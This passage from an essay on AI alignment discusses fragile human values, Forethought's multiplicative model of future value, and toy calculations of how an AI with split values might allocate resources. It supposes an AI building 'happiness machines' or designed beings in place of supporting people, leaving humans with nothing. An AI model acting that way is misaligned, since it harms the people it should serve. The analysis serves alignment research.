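An AI might also learn each part of human welfare correctly but as a separate value. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes minds that have all but one human value. A mind without boredom replays a single highly optimized experience forever. Another mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care what those feelings are about, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky concluded that losing a single dimension of value could make the future worthless.

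He now puts less emphasis on near misses of this kind. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology isn't good enough to come that close. He expects AIs to learn some terms of human values roughly correctly in training, but he expects the best outcomes by those terms to be far from what their developers hoped for.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) offers a toy model of this dependence, in which the value of the future is the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the factors average 0.5 but their product averages about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0 on the fifth has an average of 0.72 and a product of 0.

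Suppose the AI has separate values for pleasure, freedom and novelty, each with a third of the 0.01. A proportional bargain could give each about 0.0033 of all resources. The share for pleasure might go to what Forethought calls "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. The share for freedom might go to beings with endless options but no capacity to enjoy them, and the share for novelty to patterns that never repeat. The three values would then receive their full 0.01 of resources, but no one would have a good life.

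Pooling resources to support full human lives would serve each of the three values better than separate projects if such lives scored high enough on all three. Suppose a unit of resources spent on full lives scores 0.5 on each value, while a unit spent on a specialized project scores 1 on one value and 0 on the others. Pooling 0.01 units then gives each value 0.005, compared with 0.0033 from splitting them equally among specialized projects, so the bargain selects full lives. If full lives scored only 0.3, pooling would give each value 0.003, and the AI would build the specialized projects. With ten parts of equal weight, a score just above 0.1 on each would be enough, so dividing human welfare into more parts can make a bargain for full lives easier to reach.

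Two problems remain even when pooling resources satisfies the AI's values better than dividing them. If the AI doesn't value novelty, it has no reason to include any in a compromise between pleasure and freedom. And if artificial beings designed for the purpose scored 0.7 on pleasure, freedom and novelty, the AI would make those beings instead of supporting people. Their lives might be excellent, but humans would get nothing unless one of the AI's values concerned humans in particular.

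How much a missing part matters also depends on the standard used to judge a future. Forethought compares futures with the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, and accepts that many would fall far short of this and still be wonderful in absolute terms. Someone who mainly wants people now alive to live well might accept a comfortable future with little diversity, but probably not one without freedom.

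A single value that referred to people's own aims would avoid the division into parts. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that developers could in principle build an AI motivated to do what people mean, without listing every human value and its weight. They think this would be easier than settling all of moral philosophy first, but call it a pipe dream as long as companies grow AIs by training instead of designing them piece by piece.
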